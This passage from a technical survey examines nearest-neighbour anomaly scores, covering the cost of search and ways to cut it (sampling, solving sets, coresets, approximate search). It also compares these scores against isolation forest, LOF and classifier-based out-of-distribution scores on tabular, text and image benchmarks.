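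Most of the recent work wasn't designed for anomaly detection. The Sinkhorn method is for searches that match one kind of data with another, such as text with images, and *GICDM* corrects hubs to judge image generators more reliably. Better search results don't imply better anomaly scores, because a search only has to put the right examples first, while an anomaly score also has to preserve the difference between an input with close neighbours and one without.

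Local scaling, one of the older methods, shows why this matters. It divides the squared distance between x and y by r_k(x) r_k(y). If y is the k-th neighbour of x, the distance between them is r_k(x), so the result is

r_k(x)² / (r_k(x) r_k(y)) = r_k(x) / r_k(y).

Correcting for hubs in this way turns the anomaly score into a local comparison similar to LOF. If x and y both lie in a sparse region, with k-th distances of 50 each, the ratio is 1, the same as for two points in a dense region with k-th distances of 0.5. The score therefore no longer shows that the whole sparse region is unusual.

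*Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) objects more generally that researchers have developed many ways to reduce hubs but rarely ask whether hubs do harm. For anomaly detection, a direct test would compare AUROC and FPR95 before and after hub reduction, using the same network and OOD images.

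## What does it cost to score a new input, and how can the cost be cut?

Exhaustive search computes the distance from an input to every stored example, which takes about n × d multiply-adds for n examples with d coordinates. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images. With the 2,048 coordinates that Sun and colleagues use, one score takes about 2.6 billion multiply-adds, and the stored examples fill about 10.5 GB at four bytes per number.

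Running the network also takes a lot of computation. A ResNet-50, the type used in these experiments, needs about 4 billion multiply-adds to produce an image's features. Sun and colleagues measured 7.04 milliseconds per image for scores that need only the classifier's outputs and 10.31 milliseconds for the k-th neighbour distance, so the search adds about 3.3 milliseconds. Changing k made little difference to the speed as long as k was below about 1,000.

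An image that arrives alone may take longer than 3.3 milliseconds, because reading 10.5 GB in that time requires a memory speed of about 3.2 terabytes per second, which few machines had in 2022. Sun and colleagues averaged their times over all the test images, so they probably searched for many images at once, which lets the machine read each stored vector once and compare it with the whole batch.

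A Mahalanobis detector stores far less than a nearest-neighbour detector. For ImageNet it needs 1,000 class means and one matrix of 2,048 × 2,048 numbers, about 25 MB. It can transform the feature vector once with the matrix and then compare the result with each mean, which takes about 6.2 million multiply-adds, roughly 420 times fewer than exhaustive search. Yet Sun and colleagues found that it took 35.83 milliseconds, more than three times as long as the neighbour distance. A program that applies the matrix again for each of the 1,000 classes needs 4.2 billion multiply-adds, which may partly explain the slow result, so the measurement is weak evidence that the method itself is slow.

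### Stopping once the decision is certain

A detector often needs only to decide whether to flag an input, not to compute its exact score. Knorr and Ng's simplest algorithms therefore count the neighbours within the radius and stop as soon as the count exceeds the maximum allowed for an outlier.

The same shortcut works for the k-th distance, because r_k(x) > r exactly when N_r(x) < k. If the threshold is r, the search can stop once it has found k examples within r. For the summed distance, the sum of the k smallest distances found so far never rises during the search, so the search can stop once that sum is below the threshold.

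How much this saves depends on how many examples lie within the threshold, but high dimension does not remove the saving. For the earlier reference set of 50,000 normally distributed points with 2,048 coordinates, a threshold of about 62.1 with k = 50 accepts 95% of normal inputs. A typical normal input has about 730 examples within that distance, so a search in random order finds 50 of them after about 3,400 comparisons, 7% of the full number.

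The order of the reference set matters, though. If it is sorted by class, the search may go through a thousand other classes before it finds a zebra's neighbours. An anomaly always requires a full search, because the detector can't flag an input until it has checked every reference example.

### Grid cells

Knorr and Ng also describe a method that can often decide without computing any distances. It divides the space into a grid of cells and stores the number of examples in each. With two attributes and a radius r, the cells have sides of r/(2√2), so their diagonals are r/2. Points in the same cell are then at most r/2 apart, points in adjacent cells are at most r apart, and points more than three cells apart are farther than r apart.

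Adapted to a new input, the method works as follows:

1. Find the input's cell, and add up the examples in it and the 8 cells around it. If there are at least k, accept the input.
2. Otherwise, add the examples in the next two rings, which contain 40 cells. If the total is still below k, flag the input.
3. If neither rule applies, compute the distances to the examples in those 40 cells.

Most inputs in dense regions pass at step 1, but the number of cells grows quickly with the number of attributes. With d attributes, the sides of each cell shrink to r/(2√d), and the block of cells that may need checking grows to (2⌈2√d⌉ + 1)^d, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. That is 49 cells for two attributes, 6,561 for four and 161,051 for five. With ten attributes it is about 580 billion, nearly all of them empty.

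Knorr and Ng tested the grid against a nested loop, which compares pairs of records directly and stops counting early. They generated 500,000 records that imitated hockey statistics and searched for all the outliers.

| Attributes | Grid, seconds | Nested loop, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 57 | 491 |
| 4 | 114 | 224 |
| 5 | 695 | 148 |

The grid was almost nine times as fast as the nested loop with three attributes, but took nearly five times as long with five. Coarser grids did even worse at five attributes. The nested loop improved partly because Knorr and Ng gave it as much memory as the grid used, and the grid used more memory as the number of attributes grew.

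### Boxes and trees

A search tree adapts to the data instead of dividing the space evenly. It groups nearby examples, records the smallest box that contains each group, and puts small boxes inside larger ones. The distance from an input to the nearest point of a box is easy to calculate, and no example in the box can be closer than that.

Suppose an input is at (0, 0) and a box runs from 3 to 6 in the first coordinate and from 4 to 8 in the second. The box's nearest corner to the input is (3, 4), at distance 5. If the search has found k examples within 4.5, it can skip the whole box, which may hold thousands of examples. Ramaswamy and colleagues use this rule to compute k-th distances. It gives the exact score and works for new inputs as well as for points in the dataset.

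The savings shrink quickly as dimension grows. Knorr and Ng quote a lower bound for common trees (variants of R-trees and k-d trees), according to which finding all examples within a radius takes at least on the order of N^(1 − 1/d) steps for N examples. For a million examples this gives:

| Dimensions | N^(1 − 1/d) | Share of the examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 251,000 | 25% |
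| 50 | 759,000 | 76% |
| 2,048 | 993,000 | 99% |

The formula leaves out a constant factor, so the numbers show a trend and aren't exact counts. The trend arises because a million boxes give fewer slices per axis as the number of dimensions grows. In two dimensions, they can form a grid with 1,000 slices along each axis, and a straight boundary cuts through 1,000 of them. In ten dimensions, they allow only about four slices per axis, so a flat boundary cuts through a quarter of all the boxes. In fifty dimensions, most axes can't be divided even once.

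Distance concentration makes this worse, because some part of a box that spans much of the space is usually closer to the input than the input's real neighbours are. The search then has to open almost every box, and jumping around a tree is slower than reading the examples in order. Angiulli and Pizzuti (2005), in *Outlier Mining in Large High-Dimensional Data Sets*, point out that a plain scan is faster than exact neighbour indexes when there are many dimensions. A tree can be faster if the data vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates.

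### Finding only the top outliers

An analyst who needs only the strongest outliers in one dataset can avoid much more computation. To find the top 100, for example, the search keeps the 100 highest scores found so far and drops any point as soon as its score is certain to be lower than all of them. The k-th smallest distance found so far for a point can only fall as the search checks more neighbours, so a few close ones are often enough to drop the point.

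Ramaswamy and colleagues extend this to whole groups of points. They cluster the dataset and draw a box around each cluster. The distances between boxes give a lower and an upper bound on the k-th distance of every point in a box. They then select the boxes with the highest lower bounds until these contain at least 100 points. All the top 100 outliers must have a k-th distance at least as large as the lowest of the selected bounds, so any box with an upper bound below that level can be discarded without checking its points.

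On 101,000 artificial points in two dimensions, with k = 100, comparing all pairs took about five hours. A search tree took less than five minutes, not counting the time to build it, and the clustering method took about half a minute. The clustering method left only 230 candidates, although its final step also had to read about 24,600 points from boxes near them.

In the same tests, the tree lost much of its advantage as dimensions were added. It was more than 60 times as fast as comparing all pairs in two dimensions, but only about six times as fast in ten. The clustering method was still about 180 times as fast in ten dimensions, but the data suited it because Ramaswamy and colleagues shrank the clusters from a radius of 4 to 1.2 as they added dimensions, to keep the points in each cluster relatively close. Real data may not be clustered as tightly.

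The number of clusters also has to grow with the dataset. With about 6,000 clusters and a million points, the average cluster held more than k = 100 points. A point's k nearest neighbours could then all be in its own box, so the lower bounds were close to zero and the algorithm could discard few boxes. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest about k/5 points per cluster.

HilOut, Angiulli and Pizzuti's algorithm for the summed distance, uses a Hilbert curve instead of boxes. The curve is a line that winds through the whole space, and HilOut sorts the points by their position along it. Points that are close on the curve are close in space, so each point's neighbours on the curve are good candidates for its real neighbours. The sum of a point's distances to any k other points is an upper bound on its summed distance, and the curve provides a lower bound.

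Two nearby points can still be far apart along the curve. HilOut therefore shifts all the points diagonally and sorts them again, up to d + 1 times, and drops points that can no longer be among the top outliers. With k = 100 and 60 coordinates, the theory guarantees only that the true outliers' scores are at most nearly 190,000 times those of the points found. In every experiment, however, these passes found the exact answer.

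Comparing all pairs of 275,465 feature vectors from aerial photographs, each with 60 numbers, took about 46 hours. HilOut found the top 100 outliers in less than 1,300 seconds, more than 120 times as fast. It also processed 500,000 artificial points in 128 dimensions, using only 10 of the 129 possible passes. These tests do not show the loss of speed advantage that affects trees in high dimensions.

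The clustering method and HilOut save time by never calculating the exact scores of most points and by sharing the work of clustering or sorting across the whole dataset, so neither makes it fast to score one new input.

### Keeping a random sample

The simplest way to make each score cheaper is to store fewer examples. When Sun and colleagues kept a random 1% of ImageNet, the reference set shrank to about 105 MB and a search to 26 million multiply-adds. The time per image fell to 7.04 milliseconds, the same as for the classifier alone. With k reduced to 10 to match, FPR95 hardly changed on any of the four collections:

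| OOD images | Ordinary loss, all | Ordinary loss, 1% | Contrastive, all | Contrastive, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 59.77 | 59.08 | 30.18 | 30.83 |
| SUN | 68.88 | 69.53 | 48.99 | 48.91 |
| Places | 78.15 | 77.09 | 59.15 | 60.02 |
| Textures | 10.90 | 11.56 | 15.55 | 16.97 |
| Average | 54.43 | 54.32 | 38.47 | 39.18 |

Discarding 99% of the data does less damage than might be expected because the noise in neighbour distances shrinks as dimension grows. If the features vary in 15 directions, the k-th distance is typically off by only about 2%, even with k = 10. In this respect, random sampling is safer in high dimensions, where exact search trees are useless.

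The threshold is valid only for the sample size and k used to set it. If the sample shrinks to 1% and k stays the same, the k-th distance grows by about 36% in 15 dimensions, so the old threshold will flag far too many inputs.

ImageNet is also an easy case because its classes have similar sizes. If a bank has 100 rent payments among its stored examples and keeps a random 1% of the examples, there is a 37% chance that the sample contains no rent payments. Every new rent payment will then look anomalous. Sampling the same number of examples from each class avoids this but requires labels. Without them, the user may not know which rare group is missing.

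### Solving sets

Angiulli, Basta and Pizzuti (2006), in *Distance-Based Detection and Prediction of Outliers*, choose the examples to keep more deliberately. Their method scores points by summed distance and starts from a full dataset and a number of outliers to find, such as 100. Each point in the chosen subset gets a score against the full dataset, and the 100th highest score becomes the cut-off. The subset is a "solving set" if every point outside it scores below the cut-off even when neighbours can come only from the subset.

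This works because removing stored examples can never bring a neighbour closer. For a fixed k, the summed distance from a point to its k nearest neighbours is at least as large in a subset as in the full dataset. A point that scores below the cut-off against the subset must also score below it against the full dataset, so it can't be one of the top 100 outliers.

When the subset is used to score new inputs, it flags everything that the full dataset would flag with the same cut-off, but it may also raise extra alarms. Finding the smallest solving set is impractical in general, because deciding whether one of a given size exists is NP-complete, so Angiulli and colleagues use an algorithm that finds a reasonably small one. They also describe a "robust" version, which adds examples until the subset and the full dataset give the same decision for every stored point.

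They tested both on points held back from each dataset. The table gives results for 100 outliers and k = 100. An extra alarm is a flagged input that the full dataset would have accepted.

| Dataset | Stored points | Stored points at or above the cut-off | Solving set | Extra alarms | Robust set | Extra alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution, 2 attributes | 900,000 | 0.01% | 2,852 | 0.02% | 2,951 | 0.01% |
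| Aerial photographs, 60 attributes | about 248,000 | 0.04% | 1,822 | 0.25% | 2,118 | 0.10% |
| Colour histograms, 32 attributes | about 61,000 | 0.16% | 3,471 | 1.87% | 3,902 | 0.93% |

The error rates that Angiulli and colleagues call negligible are small as a share of all inputs, but large compared with the share that the full dataset would flag under such a strict cut-off. On the colour histograms, the full dataset should flag about 0.16% of new points, so the solving set raises more than ten extra alarms for each one the full dataset would raise. Setting a new threshold from held-out normal data, scored against the subset, brings the alarm rate back to its target, but some anomalies that the full dataset would flag may then be missed.

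A solving set must contain at least as many examples as the number of outliers it was built to find, so the method is better suited to very low alarm rates. A detector meant to flag 5% of ImageNet's training images would need a solving set of more than 64,000 images, five times the size of Sun and colleagues' 1% sample.

Angiulli and colleagues also compared a robust solving set with a random sample. From 100,000 points in two dimensions they built a robust set of 6,091, then scored 20,000 inputs spread evenly over the area with k = 20. The robust set gave 590 extra alarms, and a random sample of the same size gave 2,011. But they kept k and the cut-off the same for the sample as for the full dataset. In a random 6% of a two-dimensional dataset, the distance to the 20th neighbour is about four times as large as in the full dataset. Lowering k to 1 for the sample would have kept the distances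 about the same size, so the test overstates the advantage of solving sets.

On four labelled datasets, including network attacks and breast tumours, the robust sets separated normal from abnormal examples about as well as the full datasets. Changes in AUROC ranged from a fall of 1.1 points to a rise of 1.6 points.

### Coresets

A coreset is a subset that represents the full set with limited error. PatchCore's version, described earlier, repeatedly adds the patch farthest from those already kept. Reducing the stored set matters a great deal for PatchCore because each photograph has 784 patches to score. Comparing them with 200,000 stored patches requires about 157 million distances per photograph, over 100 times as many as Sun and colleagues' method needs for one image.

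The error limit comes from the triangle inequality. Suppose every discarded example lies within a distance ρ of one that remains. If an input's nearest example was at distance 2 and has been discarded, a remaining example is at most 2 + ρ from the input. The nearest-neighbour distance therefore rises by at most ρ for any input, including one from a rare normal group, whereas a random sample does not guarantee such a limit.

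The guarantee doesn't extend to larger k. An input's ten nearest examples may all have the same representative, and the second-nearest example in the coreset can then be far away. One remedy is to store how many examples each representative stands for and count it as that many neighbours. The k-th distance then also rises by at most ρ, though it can now fall by up to ρ as well.

Keeping ρ small requires very many examples when the data vary in many directions. Coresets therefore work best when the normal data contain many near-duplicates, such as photographs of the same product on the same assembly line.

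### Approximate search

Approximate search keeps the full reference set but examines only part of it for each input. Sun and colleagues point out that such methods can search billions of images in milliseconds. But their experiments used the Faiss library in its exhaustive mode, so their detection results don't show how approximation affects the score.

One common approach divides the reference set into clusters and searches only those nearest to the input. If ImageNet's 1.28 million vectors form 1,000 clusters of equal size, the search compares the input with the 1,000 cluster centres and then with the 12,800 vectors in the ten nearest clusters. This takes about 1% as many comparisons as an exhaustive search. The search misses neighbours that lie just across a boundary in a cluster it skips, and a large k makes this more likely. With k = 1,000, a search of a single cluster would return most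 of its 1,280 members, however far they were from the input.

Another approach links each stored example to a few dozen others near it. The search starts at some example, follows links to examples closer to the input, and stops when it can't find any closer. It may visit only a few thousand examples out of a million. Storing 32 links takes about 128 bytes per example, compared with 8,192 bytes for the vector itself.

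Graph search works best for inputs that resemble the stored examples, because the links connect stored examples to one another. An input far from the data may have nearest neighbours on different sides of it, with no short chain of links between them, so the search can stop in one region and miss closer examples in another. This matters less for anomaly detection than for ordinary search, because the inputs whose neighbours are most likely to be missed should get high scores anyway.

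Compressing the stored vectors saves memory as well as time. Product quantization, a widely used method, cuts each vector into pieces and, for each piece, stores only the number of the closest entry in a small catalogue. With 2,048-number vectors cut into 64 pieces and 256 entries in each piece's catalogue, every example takes 64 bytes instead of 8,192. The ImageNet reference set then shrinks from 10.5 GB to about 82 MB. To score a new input, the program first calculates the squared distance from each of its pieces to the 256 entries in that piece's catalogue. It can then get the squared distance to any compressed example by looking up 64 of these numbers and adding them.

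### What search errors do to the score

If a search misses some true neighbours but measures distances correctly, it can only raise the k-th distance and the summed distance, and only lower the radius count. These changes all make an input look more anomalous, so with a threshold set for exact search, the only errors are extra alarms.

Missed neighbours usually have little effect on the score when the misses are scattered. If a search finds each neighbour with 90% probability, the fiftieth neighbour it returns is typically about the true 56th. In 15 dimensions, this raises the distance by about 0.7%. A search that ends up in the wrong region is more serious, because it can miss all fifty neighbours and make an ordinary input look very strange.

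One way to allow for this is to score the calibration examples with the same approximate search. The threshold then accounts for the typical errors, so the false alarm rate stays on target. But the threshold is also higher, so the detector misses more anomalies.

Approximate search can only overestimate the distance to the k-th neighbour, so a detector can use it to make exactly the same decisions as exhaustive search with much less computation. If the approximate search finds k examples within the threshold, the true k-th distance is within it too, and the detector can accept the input. Only inputs that it would otherwise flag need an exhaustive search. If the threshold flags 5% of normal inputs and anomalies are rare, that is roughly one input in twenty.

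None of this holds for compressed vectors, whose distances can be too small as well as too large. An underestimate can make an anomaly look normal, and in high dimensions even a small error matters. A common precaution is to use the compressed vectors only to pick a few thousand candidates, then measure the true distances to those. Errors can then only raise the score, as before, but the full vectors must be kept available, perhaps on a slower disk.

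### Speed on graphics processors

Modern hardware makes exhaustive or nearly exhaustive comparison practical for datasets that once needed clever algorithms. Gowanlock and colleagues ranked 31,693 asteroids in all 32,752 combinations of features on a machine with four Nvidia A100 graphics processors, each with 40 GB of memory. One processor finished the radius-based rankings in 2.64 hours, including the time to choose the radius, or about 0.3 seconds per combination.

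The main bottleneck was handling the data, not calculating distances. With one process at a time, the same job took 12.65 hours because the graphics processor sat idle while results moved back to main memory. Running eight processes at once made it almost five times as fast. Adding more graphics processors didn't speed up the radius searches, and four made the nearest-neighbour searches only 2.47 times as fast as one. The rest of the machine couldn't prepare and collect the data quickly enough.

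The results were different with five million simulated asteroids, about as many as the Rubin Observatory in Chile should observe in ten years. Four graphics processors were 3.68 times as fast as one for the radius searches and 3.95 times as fast for the nearest-neighbour searches. Gowanlock and colleagues timed only the first 5% of the feature combinations and estimated the rest. They conclude that four processors could update all the rankings every month. These times are for ranking a whole dataset with at most 15 features, so they don't indicate how long it would take to score a single new input with 2,048 features.

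### Data streams

When inputs arrive continuously, the reference set can't grow forever. A sliding window keeps only the most recent examples, such as the last 10,000 payments. This stops the computation per input from growing, and it lets the detector adapt when a shopper moves to a more expensive city.

Radius counts are easy to update in a sliding window. A new payment adds one to the count of each stored payment within the radius, and a payment that leaves the window subtracts one. The k-th distance takes more work to update, because when one of a payment's k nearest neighbours leaves, the program has to find the next nearest.

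A program that keeps a current list of outliers in the window can also use the order of arrival to do less work. If a payment has k neighbours that arrived after it, it will leave the window before they do. It can't become an outlier before then, so the program can stop tracking its neighbour count.

A window can also fill up with similar frauds, which make the next one look normal. Leaving flagged payments out of the window prevents this, but it also keeps out the first payments of any legitimate new habit, so a person has to review some flagged payments and add the harmless ones.

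## How well do neighbour scores detect anomalies compared with other methods?

On tabular data, neighbour distances are among the better general-purpose anomaly scores, though isolation forest does slightly better on average. With image classifiers, the ranking of methods depends on the network, and newer scores often beat neighbour distances by a wide margin. New classes that resemble the known ones remain hard to detect.

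### Tables

In *ADBench*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2022) compared 14 unsupervised detectors on 57 datasets, of which 47 were existing tables and 10 came from images and texts. They trained each detector on 70% of a dataset and used it to score the other 30%, with the default settings from the detector's original paper. Both parts contained anomalies, so the neighbour methods had no anomaly-free reference set. The "KNN" detector scores each point by the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour.

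No unsupervised detector was significantly better than the rest across all the datasets, but the differences on individual datasets were very large. The table gives AUROC in percent for the k-th distance and for isolation forest, which splits the data with random cuts and gives high scores to points that it can isolate with only a few cuts.

| Dataset | k-th distance | Its rank out of 14 | Isolation forest |
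|---|---|---|---|
| vowels (speech) | 97.26 | 1 | 73.94 |
| magic.gamma (telescope readings) | 82.38 | 1 | 73.25 |
| pendigits (pen strokes) | 72.95 | 9 | 94.76 |
| musk (molecules) | 69.89 | 11 | 99.99 |
| shuttle (spacecraft sensors) | 69.64 | 9 | 99.56 |

Clumps of similar anomalies probably explain some of the poor results. The musk data contain 97 anomalies and the shuttle data 3,511, so an anomaly can easily have k others close by. Han and colleagues also tested the effect of clumping by adding copies of the anomalies. With six times as many anomalies, the median AUROC fell by 16.43% for unsupervised methods but only 0.05% for semi-supervised methods, which also learn from labelled anomalies.

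With only 1% of the anomalies labelled, most of the semi-supervised methods beat the best unsupervised one. A semi-supervised method is therefore worth considering when a few anomalies, such as confirmed frauds, are already known, because a plain neighbour distance can't use those labels.

Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes (2023), in *Unsupervised anomaly detection algorithms on real-world data*, compared 32 detectors on 52 tabular datasets. They averaged each method's AUROC over a range of sensible settings instead of tuning it. For neighbour distances, the settings were values of k from 5 to 30. They recommended the k-th neighbour distance for users who don't know what kind of anomaly to expect.

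In the later journal version, Bouman, Bukhsh and Heskes instead recommended extended isolation forest, a variant that also makes slanted cuts. These are the journal version's average AUROCs in percent.

| Method | All datasets | "Local" datasets | "Global" datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended isolation forest | 77.0 | 64.6 | 84.9 |
| Isolation forest | 75.9 | 63.7 | 83.7 |
| k-th distance | 74.5 | 72.2 | 77.0 |
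| Mean distance | 74.1 | 73.7 | 75.5 |
| Local outlier factor | 61.7 | 69.5 | 58.0 |

A global anomaly lies where data are sparse compared with the whole dataset, while a local anomaly lies where data are sparse only compared with a nearby group. The two neighbour distances perform more evenly across the two kinds of dataset than isolation forest does, so they are a reasonable choice for someone who suspects local anomalies but isn't sure. The mean distance had the highest average of all 33 methods on the datasets with local anomalies.

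That lead is less impressive than it looks, because Bouman and colleagues sorted the datasets into local and global groups by which methods did well on them, then compared the methods within each group. Methods that helped to define a group were bound to do well in it. They accept that the division may be too simple. A user with a new dataset also has no reliable way to tell which group it belongs to.

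### How duplicate rows changed the recommendation

The preprint removed duplicate rows from every dataset, while the journal version kept them and left out three of the preprint's datasets. In the journal version, the average AUROC of the k-th distance fell from 76.9% to 74.5%, while that of extended isolation forest hardly changed, from 77.3% to 77.0%.

Duplicates can matter a lot, as in the http dataset of web connections, where the anomalies are attacks. The full table has 567,498 rows, including 2,211 attacks. Without duplicates it has 221,900 rows and only 72 attacks, so almost all the attack rows were copies. An attack with at least k exact copies has a k-th distance of zero, so it gets the lowest possible anomaly score.

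With the duplicates kept, both neighbour distances had an AUROC of 15% on this dataset, far worse than guessing. Principal component analysis, which scores points by how poorly they fit the data's main directions of variation, reached 100%. Removing duplicates makes neighbour scores look better, but real attackers repeat their attacks. A bank or network operator who expects repeated attacks should give more weight to the journal version's results, or compare new inputs with a clean reference set.

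The same problem appears in a milder form on the musk data, where the mean distance had an AUROC of 54% and the k-th distance 63%. As explained earlier, this pattern is expected when anomalies have a few other points close to them.

Older comparisons gave similar results. According to Bouman and colleagues, a 2021 study by Soenen and colleagues tuned six methods on small labelled samples and found that isolation forest performed best, closely followed by neighbour distances. Another 2021 study, by Steinbuss and Böhm, found that the same two methods performed best on global anomalies.

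### Newer rivals on tables

Most of the recent competing methods are neural networks. *ICLAD* (2026) cites several studies in which deep models did not consistently beat strong classical methods on tabular data. *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* (2026) counts neighbour distances, isolation forest and the local outlier factor as competitive baselines, but notes that most of the recent high-performing methods rely on neural networks trained for the task.

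Some new detectors don't need training on each dataset. *Adapting prior-data fitted networks for tabular anomaly detection* (2026) describes two, TACTIC and FoMo-0D, which were trained once on artificial anomaly-detection problems and can score a new table straight away. Neighbour distances also need no training, but this is no longer a practical advantage when they are compared with these detectors.

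Neighbour distances are still a standard baseline for new detectors. *uLEAD-TabPFN* (2026), for example, compares its detector with 26 baselines that include them. *MacrOData* (2026) introduces benchmarks with thousands of tabular datasets, which could make future rankings less dependent on a familiar set of about fifty.

### Texts

Han and colleagues also turned five text collections into tabular datasets. They ran each text through BERT, a language model, and kept one summary vector per text. They treated one class of texts, such as news on a single subject, as normal. Texts from the other classes were the anomalies and made up 5% of the total. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over the choice of normal class.

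| Collection | k-th distance | Local outlier factor | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 64.11 | 71.80 | 56.74 |
| Amazon reviews | 60.03 | 56.11 | 56.13 |
| IMDb film reviews | 47.83 | 48.71 | 49.09 |
| Yelp reviews | 69.84 | 67.09 | 62.53 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 59.33 | 62.14 | 56.90 |
| Average | 60.2 | 61.2 | 56.3 |

The k-th distance was the best of the 14 methods on Yelp and beat isolation forest on four of the five collections. But all these results are poor. On IMDb, no method did better than 50.73%, which is practically chance.

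These poor results from 2022 are probably due more to the features than to the detectors. BERT learned mainly to fill in missing words, and that task doesn't require texts of the same class to lie close together. Newer text embeddings often come from training that pulls related texts together, so the 2022 results are a poor guide to how well neighbour distances would work on them.

### Images

The same benchmark includes CIFAR-10, with features from ResNet-18, a small network trained on ImageNet. The k-th distance had an AUROC of 64.75%, second to the local outlier factor at 68.57%. Bergman and colleagues reported 92.5% for a similar test, also with features from an ImageNet network. Their reference set contained no anomalies, whereas about one in twenty of the images used to train Han and colleagues' detectors was an anomaly. Neither this difference nor the small network obviously explains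 such a large gap, so a published AUROC means little without the exact features and set-up.

Tests on image classifiers compare neighbour distances with different methods, because a classifier's own outputs can also serve as anomaly scores. In *DAVIS*, Hassan and colleagues tested many scores on Swin-B, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. The out-of-distribution images came from five collections of scenes, textures, plants, animals and everyday objects. The paper describes its neighbour score as the mean distance.

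| Score | Average FPR95 | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 61.26 | 81.84 |
| Energy | 78.48 | 62.45 |
| SCALE | 97.57 | 28.54 |
| GEN | 49.62 | 86.91 |
| CADRef | 52.56 | 88.77 |
| Neighbour distance | 69.14 | 86.96 |
| Neighbour distance on DAVIS features | 37.17 | 91.59 |

SCALE rescales the network's activations before computing the energy score. GEN is a newer score based on the classifier's output probabilities, and CADRef uses differences in features between classes.

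The neighbour distance has a higher AUROC than the softmax probability on all five collections, but its average FPR95 is almost eight points worse. A small share of normal images with unusually high scores could cause this, as in the worked example of the two measures. A user who can tolerate more false alarms might therefore prefer the neighbour distance, while one who must accept 95% of normal images would do better with the softmax probability.

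The baseline may also be weaker than it should be. Hassan and colleagues don't mention scaling feature vectors to length 1 when they describe the neighbour method. Sun and colleagues, who included that step, reported an average FPR95 of 38.0% for a different vision transformer on four of these collections. On the same four, the neighbour distance on Swin-B averages 71.5%. The two transformers differ in design and training, so the missing step is only one possible reason for the gap.

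### The best score changes with the network

SCALE is nearly useless on Swin-B, but it is one of the best scores on older convolutional networks. In *Catalyst*, Hassan and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 21.89% for SCALE on an ImageNet ResNet-50, compared with 57.48% for the energy score and 64.76% for the softmax probability. SCALE's figure is more than 30 points lower than the one Sun and colleagues report for the k-th distance on an ordinarily trained ResNet-50. The two studies are roughly comparable, since their FPR95 figures for the energy score differ by less than a point.

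On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the neighbour distance has an average FPR95 of 31.02%, which is better than the softmax probability (58.33%) and the energy score (35.50%). SCALE is again much better, at 21.05%.

Mahalanobis distance on length-scaled features can also do better, as it did on average across Müller and Hein's ImageNet networks.

The last row of the Swin-B table suggests that much of this depends on the features. A network usually reduces each map of activations to its average before classifying the image. DAVIS adds to this average a multiple of the map's standard deviation, which measures how unevenly a feature appears across the image. This lowered FPR95 from 69.14% to 37.17% with the same neighbour score. Using each map's maximum instead lowered it only to 66.67%.

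With the DAVIS features, neighbour distances worked best on Swin-B and on ConvNeXt-B, a modern convolutional network. SCALE worked better than neighbour distances with the same features on ResNet-50 and three other older designs. Because the best score on one architecture may not be the best on another, it is worth testing several on the network that will be used.

### Groups of unequal density

Even with good features, a single threshold on neighbour distances works poorly when normal data form groups of different density. Suppose a bank's stored payments are 41 bus fares, one at every cent from $2.00 to $2.40, and 41 grocery bills, one at every $5 from $50 to $250. With k = 3, a normal new fare of $2.20 has a k-th distance of $0.01, while an equally normal grocery bill of $152 has a k-th distance of $7.

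The bank would like to flag a new payment of $3.40, because it is a dollar above the highest fare and a difference of even a few cents is large among fares. Its k-th distance is $1.02. Every new grocery bill has a k-th distance of at least $5, so any threshold low enough to flag the $3.40 payment also flags all of those bills. A threshold of $10 accepts all the new grocery bills within the usual range, but it also accepts every payment up to $12.38.

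The local outlier factor (LOF), mentioned earlier, deals with this in three steps:

1. For each of the k nearest examples o, calculate reach(x, o) = max(r_k(o), ‖x − o‖). This is the ordinary distance, except that it can't be smaller than the example's own k-th distance, which prevents tiny gaps between points from producing enormous densities.
2. Estimate the density at x as 1 divided by the average of these k values. Do the same for each neighbour.
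3. Divide the average density of the neighbours by the density at x.

The result is near 1 when the region around x is about as dense as the regions around its neighbours, and large when x is much more isolated than they are.

| New payment | k-th distance | LOF |
|---|---|---|
| $2.20 fare | 0.01 | 1.0 |
| $152 grocery bill | 7 | 1.0 |
| $3.40 | 1.02 | about 44 |
| $400 | 160 | about 13 |

LOF gives both normal payments the same score, and a threshold of 5 separates them from the two odd ones. It also reverses the order of the odd payments. The $400 payment is much farther from anything in the reference set than the other odd payment is, but its neighbours are grocery bills that are already $5 apart, so it is less isolated relative to their spacing.

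### Does the correction help in practice?

LOF does help when the user is looking for local anomalies. To test this, Han and colleagues fitted a mixture of normal distributions to real data and drew artificial local anomalies from the same mixture with its covariances multiplied by five. LOF was significantly better than the other unsupervised methods at finding them. The k-th distance was best at finding global anomalies, which were spread evenly over a region slightly larger than the range of the data. Sun and colleagues' theorem assumes a similar even spread of anomalies, so the k-th distance should do well here.

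In Bouman and colleagues' averages over real tabular datasets, LOF did much worse than either neighbour distance. Even on the local datasets, it scored 69.5%, compared with 73.7% for the mean distance. Most of the datasets apparently have anomalies that are far from normal data in absolute terms, and LOF discards that information.

For example, suppose the bank's data also contain four frauds, of $600, $700, $800 and $900. When the bank scores its stored payments against one another, the $700 fraud has a third-neighbour distance of $200, while no stored fare or grocery bill has one above $15, so the k-th distance finds the fraud easily. The fraud's LOF is only about 1.1, because its three nearest neighbours are the other frauds, which are as isolated as it is.

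This problem gets worse as anomalies become more common, which may explain why studies appear to disagree about LOF. Bouman and colleagues report that LOF was among the best methods in Campos and colleagues' experiments, and suggest that this was because those experiments covered few datasets and had a low share of anomalies. Campos and colleagues also compared methods at their best values of k, while Bouman and colleagues averaged over many values.

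On the embeddings, neither LOF nor the k-th distance was consistently better. LOF beat the k-th distance on AG News and CIFAR-10, but on FashionMNIST, a collection of clothing photographs, its AUROC was 67.57%, compared with 86.60% for the k-th distance. A user who expects isolated anomalies beside dense groups has good reason to try LOF. Otherwise, the plain k-th distance is the safer default.

### Near and far OOD inputs

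OOD researchers distinguish near-OOD inputs, which come from new classes that resemble the known ones, from far-OOD inputs, which look very different. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 photographs are near-OOD because they show similar animals, vehicles and objects in the same format. Images of house numbers and textures are far-OOD.

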